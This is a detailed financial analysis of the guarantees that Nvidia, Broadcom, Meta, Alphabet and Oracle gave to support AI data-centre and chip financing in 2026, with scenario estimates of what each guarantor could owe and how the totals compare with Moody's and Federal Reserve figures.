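On 10 August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The six firms aim to raise more than $500 billion for customers that want Nvidia's computing equipment. A memorandum of understanding states what the parties intend to do but usually isn't binding, and these partnerships still depended on final agreements.

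The $500 billion would come from outside investors. Nvidia describes it as the total that several financing platforms might raise over time, rather than a single fund or a commitment to one customer. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that special-purpose vehicles would borrow up to tens of billions of dollars at a time, with the computing equipment as collateral, and lease the equipment to Nvidia's customers. That structure resembles Big Sky. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) explains that each investment firm would assess deals one by one and then ask Nvidia for an allocation.

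It is unclear how much of this money is new. Executives told Brush and colleagues that many deals already in progress would count toward the total. Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management thought the program would in effect make Nvidia's products cheaper without a real price cut, but also make future demand depend more on credit conditions.

The program may also change under new management. Jensen Huang, who announced it, resigned as chief executive in November. His interim successor, Colette Kress, said Nvidia would remain selective about financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

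The $500 billion therefore doesn't belong in a total of guarantees. Only the part that Nvidia agreed to support would count.

### What "up to 25 percent" means

Nvidia wrote that in some cases it may provide residual-value support "for up to 25% of an opportunity", which it would assess project by project. This wording suggests that the 25 percent limit applies to each deal, rather than to the whole program or to the value that the chips will keep.

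The law firm Pinsent Masons instead reads the offer as a guarantee that leased chips will keep at least 25 percent of their value. Under either reading, Nvidia could lose at most $25 on chips that cost $100, but it would start paying at very different chip prices. Suppose a contract sets an agreed value of $60 after three years and limits Nvidia's support to $25. The table compares that contract with a promise that the chips will be worth at least $25.

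| Sale price of the chips | Nvidia pays with an agreed value of $60 and a cap of $25 | Nvidia pays with a minimum value of $25 |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | $0 | $0 |
| $40 | $20 | $0 |
| $10 | $25 | $15 |
| $0 | $25 | $25 |

If Nvidia guaranteed 25 percent of the chips' original value, it would pay nothing until they had lost three-quarters of their price. With its payments capped at 25 percent instead, it could owe the full amount much sooner, depending on the agreed value. Nvidia has not published a standard agreed value, and each contract would presumably set its own. It also hasn't defined "an opportunity", which could mean the cost of a project or only the debt.

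If Nvidia gave the maximum support to every deal and the program reached $500 billion, its guarantees would total $125 billion. That is an upper limit for the program as announced, and the actual total should be far lower because Nvidia offered support only in some cases.

Nvidia calls its 25 percent substantially lower than the support in other financings of computing equipment. That is true of Broadcom's two deals, where the guarantees cover about 83 and 69 percent of the money raised. But the cost of Nvidia's support will also depend on the order in which losses are absorbed, because a smaller guarantee can cost more if it takes losses first. Suppose a $100 financing loses $25. A guarantor covering the first $25 of losses would pay all of it. A guarantor of the safest $85 would pay only $10, because the other investors would absorb the first $15.

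### The $105 billion guarantee in Ohio

Nvidia's largest guarantee is separate from the $500 billion program and covers the PORTS-Pike campus in Piketon, Ohio, rather than chips. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is developing the campus. OpenAI will rent data centers there under 20-year leases and, with limited exceptions, fill them with Nvidia's equipment.

Nvidia's guarantee supports about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. It covers the costs of building data centers and transmission lines and buying power, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. Nvidia would have to pay only if OpenAI becomes insolvent, or misses a payment and fails to correct it in time.

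Nvidia's exposure starts in phases as SB Energy meets certain conditions, such as having a data center ready for service. According to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, Kress expected the first phase to start in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which runs from early 2028 to early 2029. The exposure from each phase falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

As an illustration, suppose the campus opens in four equal phases, one year apart, and the exposure from each phase falls evenly over 20 years.

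| Time after the first phase opens | Nvidia's maximum exposure |
|---|---|
| At the opening | about $26 billion |
| 3 years, when the last phase opens | about $97 billion |
| 10 years | about $60 billion |
| 20 years | about $8 billion |

On this schedule, Nvidia's exposure never reaches $105 billion, because OpenAI will have paid some rent on the early buildings before the last one opens. More than half of Nvidia's exposure in Ohio would remain after ten years, whereas in Big Sky, Anthropic should repay all the debt Broadcom guaranteed within about five. Nvidia has in effect promised to support OpenAI into the 2040s, well beyond the useful life of the first chips on the campus.

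The guarantee could also grow, because Nvidia has an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more as the site expands. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would add about $94 billion and bring the limit for the campus to almost $200 billion. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported talks on a guarantee of as much as $250 billion, so the contract Nvidia signed may be only the first half of the original plan. Brush and colleagues note that Bloomberg also reported talks about financing $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases for the campus. That financing would be separate from the guarantee on the buildings.

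Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to take the risk. Kress estimated that each generation of equipment on the campus could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At the 75 percent gross margin Nvidia earned in the summer of 2026, one generation would produce about $113 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, more than the entire guarantee. This comparison overstates the benefit, because Nvidia might have sold many of the same chips elsewhere. If OpenAI failed early, Nvidia would also lose the later generations of sales at the same time as lenders claimed on the guarantee.

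### From $108.5 billion to $118 billion

Fortune (2026) reports that in late August, Nvidia disclosed a maximum exposure of $108.5 billion across all its guarantees. That total was the $105 billion for Ohio plus the $3.5 billion for the data center leases of smaller companies that rent out computing power.

By November the maximum had risen to $118 billion. The limit for Ohio was still $105 billion, so the other guarantees must have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in one quarter. These guarantees support companies that are probably weaker than OpenAI.

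Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is hardly evidence that the Ohio guarantee is safe, because no part of it is due to take effect before 2028.

The $118 billion is large even for Nvidia, whose accounts for July show $33.4 billion of debt and $56.6 billion of cash and marketable debt securities. But its business generated $74.4 billion of cash in the first half of its financial year, according to NVIDIA (2026). At that rate, it would take nine to ten months to generate $118 billion, before investment, dividends and share buybacks. Nvidia could therefore probably survive even the worst case, provided its customers' failure didn't also destroy much of its income.

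Some of Nvidia's support doesn't appear under guarantees. Peddie reports that Nvidia has signed data center leases of about 15 years, which should begin in its fiscal years 2028 and 2029, and that it expects to pass them on to other companies. If nobody takes over a lease, Nvidia has to pay the rent, which could cost it as much as guaranteeing the rent of a tenant that then failed.

### Google's support for data center leases

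Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $43.8 billion of "credit backstops we have provided to data center VIEs" for mid-2026. A VIE, or variable interest entity, is an accounting category that includes many special-purpose vehicles. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of seven companies' filings, adds other promises and puts Alphabet's total guarantees at $51.4 billion.

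Google, for example, has guaranteed Fluidstack's leases at the TeraWulf data center in upstate New York. If Fluidstack failed and Google took over the leases, Google could use the space itself, so a claim on the guarantee might cost it much less than the guaranteed rent.

Bloomberg's $70 billion was already an incomplete count of the industry's guarantees when it was published, because it left out Alphabet's backstops. These are larger than Meta's two guarantees combined and were already in Alphabet's accounts. Bloomberg may have left them out because they come from many leases rather than one large, named deal.

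Google's support and Broadcom's guarantees can also depend on the same customer, Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, lenders could make claims on both companies at about the same time. The two amounts can still be added without double counting, because one covers buildings and the other covers equipment.

### Totals in the trillions

Several organizations published much larger figures in 2026. Moody's published three, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published one in July, and the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) followed in November.

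| Date | Source | Companies | Contents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Moody's | Five hyperscalers | Leases signed but not yet begun | $662 billion |
| July | Moody's | Hyperscalers | Off-balance-sheet deals that Moody's considers equivalent to debt | $1.2 trillion |
| July | Nikkei | Large technology companies | Commitments outside reported debt | $1.65 trillion |
| September | Moody's | Five companies | Off-balance-sheet obligations, including guarantees | $2.8 trillion |
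| November | Federal Reserve | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle | Leases not yet begun, purchase contracts and guarantees | More than $3 trillion |

Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts the leases at 113 percent of the five companies' adjusted debt.

Moody's total more than quadrupled between February and September. The companies signed many new leases in that time, but much of the increase probably comes from a wider definition, which may now include purchase contracts. Cape Fear Advisors counts $1.93 trillion of these contracts at the Fed's seven companies, including $279 billion at Nvidia, which leaves about $1.65 trillion at the other six. Adding that to Moody's July figure gives $2.85 trillion, close to Moody's September total.

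If Moody's September count covered the same five hyperscalers as in February, it left out Broadcom and Nvidia, two of the largest guarantors. It would then have missed most guarantees despite including them in its definition.

The Fed's total is the most useful of the five for judging guarantees, because the Fed names the companies it covers and includes both chip makers. The total combines more than $1 trillion of leases with more than $2 trillion of purchase contracts and guarantees, according to Lichtenberg. Fed Governor Michael Barr said these obligations had grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, as EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports.

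### Why leases and purchase contracts are different

Unlike a guarantor, which hopes never to pay, a company that signs a lease or purchase contract expects to pay in full for something it wants.

| Commitment | When the company pays | What it gets | What happens on its balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease not yet begun | Regularly, once the building is ready | Use of the building | The rent becomes a liability when the lease begins |
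| Purchase contract | On delivery, or under some contracts even if it no longer wants the goods | Chips, memory, electricity and other supplies | An unpaid bill becomes a liability after delivery |
| Guarantee | Only after a default or departure, if the asset or its sale doesn't cover the agreed amount | Little or nothing, apart from any right to take over the lease or asset | A small amount at first or none, and more if a loss becomes likely |

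In mid-2026, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly five times the $70 billion. It should be able to pay the rent from the income that the data centers help it earn, but it will owe the same rent if customers want less computing power than it expected. It would then lose the rent on any space it couldn't use or pass on to another tenant, and that loss could be large even if no other company defaulted.

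The Fed's second group covers "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the buyer owes money whether or not it accepts the goods. Such obligations can grow quickly. Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly because the company wanted to secure memory for its chips. The $160 billion increase was more than twice the $70 billion, but it mostly meant that Nvidia expected to sell more. It would become a problem if orders fell and Nvidia had to pay for memory it couldn't use.

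Not all of these contracts concern AI, either. Alphabet has the largest amount, $707 billion, but this covers content as well as energy and supplies.

Holders of a company's ordinary bonds can be more certain that leases and purchase contracts will use its cash than that guarantees will. Lease and contract payments are also easier to plan for, because the company knows roughly when each is due and controls most of the business that funds it. A large claim on a guarantee would probably arrive suddenly, after another company had failed.

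### Why the totals should not be added together

The sum of the five totals, about $9.3 trillion, is meaningless because the totals include many of the same contracts, counted at different dates. A Microsoft lease signed in January could be in all five. The Fed's total already includes guarantees, so adding the $70 billion to it would double-count Meta's Louisiana guarantee and probably Broadcom's first one.

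Even a single total counts some equipment twice. Nvidia puts the memory it orders into chips, which it sells to companies such as Microsoft. If Microsoft has also committed to buying those chips, their price includes the memory, so the total counts the memory at both companies. Each company does owe its own supplier, but the total overstates how much equipment the industry has agreed to buy.

The totals shouldn't be added to reported debt either. The Fed warns that its figures are "not directly comparable" with debt because they are undiscounted, so a dollar of rent due in 20 years counts as much as one due tomorrow. Rent of $1 billion a year for 20 years adds $20 billion to such a total but is worth about $12.5 billion today at a 5 percent discount rate.

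Reported debt also leaves out future interest, whereas rent includes the landlord's financing costs. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for 20 years at 5 percent and repays the principal at the end. It will pay $20 billion in total but report a debt of $10 billion. A lease with the same total payments would add $20 billion to the Fed's count. Lichtenberg reports that the seven companies' reported debt was likely to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026. Their off-balance-sheet commitments are almost four times as large, but the ratio would be considerably lower if both were measured the same way. The commitments would still be much larger than the debt.

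### Guarantees are a small part of the Fed's total

The Fed published one figure for purchase contracts and guarantees combined. Cape Fear Advisors separated them by adding up the three kinds of commitment in each company's accounts for the date nearest to 30 June 2026.

| Commitment | Reconstructed amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | 36% |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% |
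| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | just under 4% |
| Total | $3.18 trillion | |

The method is reasonable: the parts add up, apart from rounding, and the total is within about 4 percent of the $3.07 trillion that Cape Fear Advisors reads from the Fed's chart for the same date. The lease figure matches less closely with the roughly $1 trillion in the chart, so the Fed's staff evidently classified some commitments differently.

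The largest judgment call is whether to include Alphabet's $43.8 billion of backstops, which make up 38 percent of the guarantees. Including them seems right, because Google would have to pay if certain tenants failed, whatever Alphabet calls the promise. Leaving them out would not change the result much, because guarantees are a small part of the total either way. Their share would fall to about 2.3 percent.

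The reconstruction's cutoff date makes more difference, because it excludes Meta's $13 billion guarantee in El Paso, Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio and Broadcom's second guarantee. Adding those and Nvidia's smaller new guarantees raises total guarantees to about $286 billion. If nothing else had changed since June, their share would be 8 to 9 percent. Leases and purchase contracts have probably grown too, so the share in November was likely lower.

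The guarantees' share of 4 or even 9 percent doesn't measure their share of the risk. A company that pays $1 billion in rent gets the use of a building, but one that pays $1 billion under a guarantee may get nothing in return. According to Fan Zhijing's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), the Fed pays particular attention to chip makers that guarantee the resale value of chips and often own shares in the companies that buy them. In a downturn, such a chip maker could lose sales and, at the same time, lose money on its guarantees and its shares in customers. The Fed therefore thinks these companies may be much more exposed than their recorded liabilities suggest.

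None of the totals covers everything that could trigger a claim. The Ohio campus also depends on OpenAI's rent, SB Energy's construction and new power plants, and Cape Fear Advisors points out that all three are outside the Fed's group of seven companies. So is Anthropic's commitment to lease $125.2 billion of chip capacity. These promises are the most likely to fail first, and the big companies gave guarantees because lenders did not want to depend on them.

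### Too low for guarantees, too high for likely debts

The table below adds up the known guarantees from the five companies that had given any. It uses June figures for Alphabet and Oracle on both dates, so the November total could be too low.

| Guarantor | 15 August 2026 | November 2026 | In the $70 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $41 billion | $41 billion | Yes |
| Broadcom | $29 billion | about $72.5 billion | First guarantee only |
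| Nvidia | $3.5 billion | $118 billion | No |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $51.4 billion | No |
| Oracle | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion | No |
| Total | about $128 billion | about $286 billion | |

The $70 billion covered only a little over half of the amount of guarantees outstanding when Bloomberg published the figure, and about a quarter of the amount outstanding three months later. All of the increase in the table came from Nvidia and Broadcom, which were helping customers use their chips.

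The $70 billion is almost certainly too high as an estimate of what the guarantors will owe, and the $286 billion is even further off. Both figures add up the contractual maximums, which the guarantors would owe only in a total failure at the worst moment. Much of the exposure also hasn't started yet. Exposure from Broadcom's second guarantee should begin in 2027, when the first chips arrive. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee and Meta's El Paso lease should follow in 2028, and Meta's Louisiana leases in 2029. Together these account for about $190 billion, or two-thirds of the November total.

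The whole $286 billion would fall due only if OpenAI, Anthropic and many smaller tenants all defaulted, Meta abandoned both campuses, and the buildings and chips were all worthless. Even then, the guarantors would probably not owe that much at any one time, because Anthropic should have repaid most of Big Sky before the last buildings in Ohio open.

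## How much could the guarantors have to pay?

Broadcom would owe roughly $5 billion to $12 billion if Anthropic defaulted two years into Big Sky and the used chips sold for 20 to 40 percent of their cost. Meta would owe about $17.5 billion if it left both campuses at the first opportunity and they were worth half their guaranteed value. These are scenarios, not forecasts, because the amounts depend mainly on what used AI chips will sell for and what another tenant would pay for a campus Meta no longer wants, and nobody knows either yet.

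### Broadcom's bill for Big Sky

The simplest calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The vehicle borrows all $30 billion of guaranteed notes on the first day, at 5.75 percent interest.
- Rent repays the notes in five equal annual payments of about $7.1 billion, which cover both interest and principal.
- The equipment costs $35 billion.
- Anthropic defaults just after the second payment, when about $19 billion of the guaranteed debt is left.
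- The vehicle sells all the equipment immediately, at no expense, and the guaranteed notes receive the proceeds.

The full repayment within five years matches what Zhang reports about the notes. The last column shows what Broadcom would owe if Anthropic had paid only interest for the first two years.

| Sale price as a share of cost | Proceeds | Broadcom owes, with repayment | Broadcom owes, without repayment |
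|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $21 billion | $0 | $9 billion |
| 40% | $14 billion | $5 billion | $16 billion |
| 20% | $7 billion | $12 billion | $23 billion |
| 0% | $0 | $19 billion | $29 billion (the ceiling) |

Two years of repayments reduce what Broadcom would have to pay by $9 billion to $11 billion, depending on the chips' sale price. After those repayments, Broadcom owes nothing if the chips sell for at least 54 percent of their cost, compared with 86 percent without the repayments.

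Broadcom could also take over the lease and rent the chips to someone else. It would then pay at least $8.2 billion a year for three more years, including what the vehicle owes on the junior notes. This would be cheaper than a sale of the chips at 20 percent of their cost if the new customer paid more than about 45 percent of Anthropic's rent. If the chips could be sold for 40 percent of their cost, the new customer would have to pay more than about 77 percent of that rent.

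### What the real borrowing schedule changes

The vehicle is borrowing in about 16 installments over a little more than a year, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), and should have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Staggering the borrowing keeps the guaranteed debt below $30 billion.

Bank of America used a staged schedule of this kind in August 2026 to estimate that Broadcom's exposure would peak at about $26 billion in September 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom* (2026). That looks about right, since sixteen equal monthly installments, each repaid over five years, would give a peak of $26 billion to $27 billion.

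The bank put Broadcom's largest loss at only about $2.9 billion. It assumed that the chips lose 20 percent of their value each year and that a default would cut the sale price by another 25 percent. On those assumptions, the chips would sell for 48 percent of their cost after two years.

This result depends heavily on the 20 percent annual decline. The next table keeps the bank's 25 percent reduction but includes faster annual declines. It uses the earlier, simpler schedule, with all the borrowing on the first day, so its figures for a 20 percent decline differ slightly from the bank's.

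| Anthropic defaults after | Chips lose 20% a year | Chips lose 30% a year | Chips lose 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $3.7 billion | $6.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 2 years | $2.2 billion | $6.1 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 3 years | $0 | $4.0 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 4 years | $0 | $0.4 billion | $3.3 billion |

If chip prices fall by 40 percent a year instead of 20, a default after two years costs Broadcom more than four times as much. Bank of America had a business interest in such deals, since it helped lead the second Anthropic financing two months later.

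### What a used AI chip is worth

Nobody has published a resale price for the chips in Big Sky. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, found no estimate in any filing connected with the deal. Bank of America noted that chips of this kind have no mature second-hand market. The available evidence is indirect and mostly concerns Nvidia's chips, which have more potential buyers.

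Rental prices have moved in both directions. In June 2025, Amazon's cloud business cut its list prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, by up to 44 percent. In January 2026, it raised the price of reserved time on the slightly newer H200 by about 15 percent. Older chips can evidently hold their value during a shortage. After a cut like Amazon's in 2025, Broadcom would do better to take over the lease than to sell the chips for 20 percent of their cost, if it could rent them all out.

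Investors also disagree about how long the chips remain useful. Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that AI chips last only two to three years. The big technology companies mostly spread the chips' cost over five or six years. Burry estimated that the companies would understate depreciation, the yearly cost of wear and aging, by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

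Nvidia replied that chips it had shipped about six years earlier were still running at full capacity. Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, said that when the first contract for a batch of H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them to a new customer at 95 percent of the original price. Both companies benefit if investors believe that old chips stay valuable. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being profitable.

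This dispute affects how much Broadcom could owe. If chips lose value evenly, one that lasts three years is worth a third of its cost after two years, and one that lasts six years is worth two-thirds. Broadcom would owe about $7 billion if Big Sky's chips sold for a third of their cost, and nothing if they sold for two-thirds. Bank of America's 20 percent annual decline leaves 64 percent after two years, before the reduction for a default. That is close to the six-year figure, so the bank in effect started from the technology companies' view rather than Burry's.

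Another clue is how much lenders will advance against AI chips. Octus, a credit news service, describes a loan led by JPMorgan for 75 percent of the chips' cost. The borrower, Volta, is a young company with a $10 billion contract with Anthropic, and its total debt would be 105 percent of the chips' cost. Lenders expect income from the contract to repay most of the loan, so the 75 percent isn't an estimate of resale value. But the guaranteed notes in Big Sky provided roughly 85 percent, which suggests that Broadcom's support persuaded lenders to advance more against the same kind of asset.

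On this evidence, a pessimistic but realistic price for a forced sale after two years is 40 percent of the original cost. The price would probably fall to 20 percent only if there were a glut of computing power and very few bidders.

### How likely Anthropic is to default

Broadcom pays only if Anthropic defaults. The rating agency KBRA graded Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, but relied on selected company data, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reports that investment managers expected Anthropic's debt to be rated BB, one step lower, after its stock market listing in November.

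Anthropic could easily afford Big Sky if that were its only commitment. Its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the rent needed to repay the vehicle's debt is about $8.2 billion a year. The greater danger is its other commitments, which total $900.9 billion through 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing or raising money. Broadcom wrote in an April filing, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, that Anthropic's use of the chips is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success".

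If Anthropic has a 10 percent chance of defaulting, and a default would cost Broadcom between $5 billion and $12 billion, Broadcom's expected cost is $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion. This is less than the guarantee's value of roughly $2 billion, as estimated from the gap in interest rates. Lenders may have feared a worse outcome or wanted extra interest for taking a risk that was hard to judge. The 10 percent is only an illustration, since Anthropic has no long record of repaying debt.

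### What Meta would owe if it left

Meta can first leave El Paso in about 2032 and Hyperion in 2033. The table assumes that the thresholds will have fallen by then to $11 billion for El Paso and $24 billion for Hyperion, which is close to the debt likely to remain on Hyperion.

| Value of the campus as a share of the threshold | Meta owes for Hyperion | Meta owes for El Paso | Meta owes for both |
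|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $6 billion | about $3 billion | about $9 billion |
| 50% | $12 billion | $5.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| 25% | $18 billion | about $8 billion | about $26 billion |

If the thresholds had not fallen at all, these amounts would be about a sixth higher.

After the first tenant leaves, a campus's value depends on how long it stays empty and what the next tenant pays. Sixteen more years of Meta's current rent at Hyperion would be worth about $30 billion in 2033, discounted at the bonds' 6.6 percent interest rate. If the campus instead stood empty for two years and a new tenant then paid the same rent, it would be worth about $24 billion, and Meta would owe almost nothing. If that tenant paid half as much, the campus would be worth about $12 billion, half the assumed threshold. These estimates leave out the owner's running costs and anything the campus is worth after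 2049.

The campus would therefore lose 50 percent of its value if it stood empty for two years and then earned half the rent, even though it would still be usable. A tenant willing to pay full rent could probably move in sooner, unless the building needed major changes.

We have no sales of comparable empty campuses to test these figures against, but loans for other sites give a rough comparison. Epoch AI lists five data centers that Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use, with $15.2 billion of debt for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. The debt ranges from about $7.7 million to $13.3 million per megawatt. Meta's guarantee in El Paso starts at about $13 million per megawatt, near the top of that range. Lenders made these loans for buildings that already had a tenant signed up and some support from Google, so they could easily expect less for an empty campus.

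### Why Meta's risk is easier to control

Meta decides whether to renew its leases, so it can wait to leave until the campus is worth more or Meta has more cash, but waiting could cost more. If Hyperion were worth a quarter of its threshold in 2033, leaving would cost Meta $18 billion. Renewing for four years would cost about $12.3 billion in rent. If the threshold then fell to $20 billion and the campus was still worth a quarter of it, leaving in 2037 would cost another $15 billion, bringing the total to over $27 billion. Renewing would therefore make sense only if Meta could use the space or expected the market to recover.

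Broadcom has no such choice, because whether Anthropic defaults depends largely on Anthropic's sales, spending and other lenders. At most, Broadcom can try to delay a default by lending Anthropic money under their $42 billion agreement. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the agreement creates potential conflicts of interest. If Anthropic were struggling, Broadcom would have to decide whether to help based partly on how much it would otherwise have to pay under its guarantee.

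### What the two companies can afford

| | Broadcom, early August 2026 | Meta, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and marketable securities | $24.0 billion | $90.3 billion |
| Debt | $59.4 billion | $83.7 billion |
| Free cash flow in the latest quarter | $13.7 billion | $0.8 billion |

A $5 billion payment on Big Sky would be a minor burden for Broadcom, equal to about five weeks of free cash flow. A $12 billion payment would take half of its cash, or about eleven weeks of free cash flow. That would hurt, but it would hardly threaten Broadcom's credit rating by itself.

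Those comparisons use the cash flow of a company whose AI business is thriving. Broadcom (2026) reported $29.6 billion in revenue for the latest quarter, including $16.7 billion from AI chips and networking. If all the AI revenue disappeared, Broadcom would still have its software business, which had $8.8 billion in revenue that quarter. At the previous quarter's 79 percent operating margin, software would produce about $7 billion in operating profit. Interest and dividends take about $3.9 billion a quarter, so Broadcom would have around $3 billion left before tax, plus whatever its other chips earned. It could pay $12 billion from its cash, but would need about a year to replace that money, or less if it cut the dividend.

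The second Anthropic deal could greatly increase what Broadcom owes. If its $43.5 billion of guaranteed debt carries the same interest rate and repayment schedule as Big Sky, about $27.5 billion would remain unpaid after two years. If the $63 billion of equipment backing that debt then sold for 40 percent of its original price, Broadcom would owe about $2 billion. At 20 percent, it would owe about $15 billion, bringing the total for the two deals to about $27 billion, more than all of Broadcom's cash. That total is slightly too high for a single default affecting both deals, because the second deal starts later and Anthropic would have repaid more of Big Sky by the time the second deal was two years old.

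### What would threaten a credit rating

Rating agencies look closely at leverage, or debt divided by yearly EBITDA. Broadcom's results and its forecast for the final quarter imply EBITDA of about $71 billion for fiscal 2026, before deducting stock-based compensation. The table shows Broadcom's approximate leverage if an agency counted the full guarantees as debt.

| What counts as debt | Amount | Leverage |
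|---|---|---|
| Reported debt only | $59 billion | 0.8 times |
| With the Big Sky guarantee | $88 billion | 1.2 times |
| With both guarantees | $132 billion | 1.8 times |

S&P said in 2025 that it would consider raising Broadcom's rating if net leverage, which subtracts cash from debt, stayed below 2.5 times, according to Investing.com's *S&P Global Ratings upgrades Broadcom to ’A-’ on AI momentum* (2025). If Broadcom's earnings hold up, even the full amount of both guarantees would not push its net leverage above that level. S&P has called the Big Sky backstop a "debt-like obligation", according to Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*, and Bank of America thought S&P was inclined to count such guarantees as debt.

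A collapse in earnings would matter more than the guarantee payments. In one of Bank of America's tests, described by Wallstreetcn, there were large-scale defaults, selling the chips raised less than the debt, and Broadcom lost all of its AI earnings. Its leverage rose to about 2.2 times. In a harsher test, the chips could not be sold and Broadcom had to add the platform's entire debt to its balance sheet. Its net leverage reached about 3 times by the end of 2028, even without share buybacks. The bank thought Broadcom would still be investment grade, but it would probably struggle to keep its A- rating.

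The main threat to Broadcom's rating is the planned growth of the platform. Bank of America estimates that if Broadcom's guarantees reached the projected $370 billion, it would lose about $42 billion if every customer defaulted and about $10.5 billion if a quarter did. The bank considers a default by every customer unrealistic and expects Broadcom to have $85 billion of free cash flow after dividends in 2027. But the bank again assumes that chips lose 20 percent of their value a year. At 40 percent, a rough calculation puts the loss if every customer defaulted at around $170 billion, almost three times Broadcom's present debt. If a quarter defaulted, Broadcom would lose more than $40 billion while its chip sales were falling.

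Broadcom would have other bills to pay in such a slump. In May, it had $128.1 billion of binding purchase commitments, mostly for inventory, with $55.2 billion due in fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion in fiscal 2028. It normally pays suppliers with money from selling the finished chips. If customers stopped buying, it might have to pay both for parts it couldn't use and for the chips it had guaranteed. Its unused $7.5 billion credit line would cover only a small part of these commitments.

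Meta is in a stronger position. The $17.5 billion it would owe if both campuses lost half of their guaranteed value is less than a fifth of its cash and securities. Even the table's worst case, $26 billion, is less than the $31.1 billion it spent on capital investment in a single quarter. Meta would most likely leave because it needed fewer data centers, so it could probably cut that spending at the same time.

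The timing also helps Meta. S&P Global Ratings expects all six hyperscalers it follows, presumably including Meta, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and does not expect a recovery until 2029. Meta's first chance to leave either campus at the end of a lease term comes about three years later, in 2032. Without a recovery, Meta would have less cash and more debt by then, and a $26 billion payment could contribute to a downgrade. The rating agency KBRA calculates that six of the seven large AI companies in its study have lease-adjusted leverage below 1.5 times, but warns that their growing commitments are reducing their financial flexibility.

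Oracle's downgrade in July 2026 shows that a company can lose a rating without anyone claiming on a guarantee. S&P allowed leverage of up to 4 times at Oracle's previous rating and forecast about 4.5, according to PPC Land. It also expected Oracle to spend nearly $42 billion more than it took in during the fiscal year. Meta and Broadcom are far below Oracle's level of debt, but their higher ratings come with stricter limits. Either company could be downgraded for heavy borrowing or weak earnings years before its guarantees cost it anything.

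## Why do creditors worry, and what speaks against the worry?

Creditors have good reason to worry, because the guarantors would probably have to pay during a slump, when their own sales were falling, and because most of the guarantees now depend on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Caps, repayments and junior lenders reduce the possible losses but do little about either problem. Critics also compare the guarantees to the loans that telecom-equipment makers gave their customers around 2000, which is useful but a little too gloomy, because today's guarantors earn far more cash.

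The unease goes beyond the few investors in Bloomberg's report. Almost 40 percent of fund managers in a Bank of America survey thought the hyperscalers' capital spending was the most likely source of a panic in the debt market, according to Patterson and Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* The survey covered spending in general, though, not guarantees.

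### Guarantees fall due in a slump

CreditSights compared Nvidia's residual-value support to "writing a put" and called it pro-cyclical, meaning it amplifies booms and busts. According to Long, CreditSights reasoned that the support costs almost nothing in a boom and matters most in a severe downturn, when customers default and their hardware loses value.

In a boom, few customers default and used chips sell well, so guarantees cost a chip maker almost nothing. Customers then borrow more and buy more chips, which keeps sales high and makes the next guarantee look safe. In a slump, the weakest customers default and lenders sell those customers' chips. Those sales push down prices, which increases the likely shortfall on every other guarantee. Female Invest's *Nvidia’s chips may be novel, but its ‘circular financing’ isn’t*, a reprint of a Financial Times article, calls this a "double blow",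 since the chip maker loses both its customer and the money it had at risk.

John Lloyd of Janus Henderson replies that this would take an extreme event, a collapse in the growth of token use, and he sees no sign of one. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process. Demand was strong in 2026. Judge (2026), in *The AI Threat to Financial Stability*, cites a rumor that Anthropic's revenue had reached about $60 billion a year by October. According to a Wallstreetcn commentary, the large cloud companies had $1.45 trillion of signed orders in July and still could not supply enough computing power. However, some of those orders presumably came from AI developers that need outside money to pay for them.

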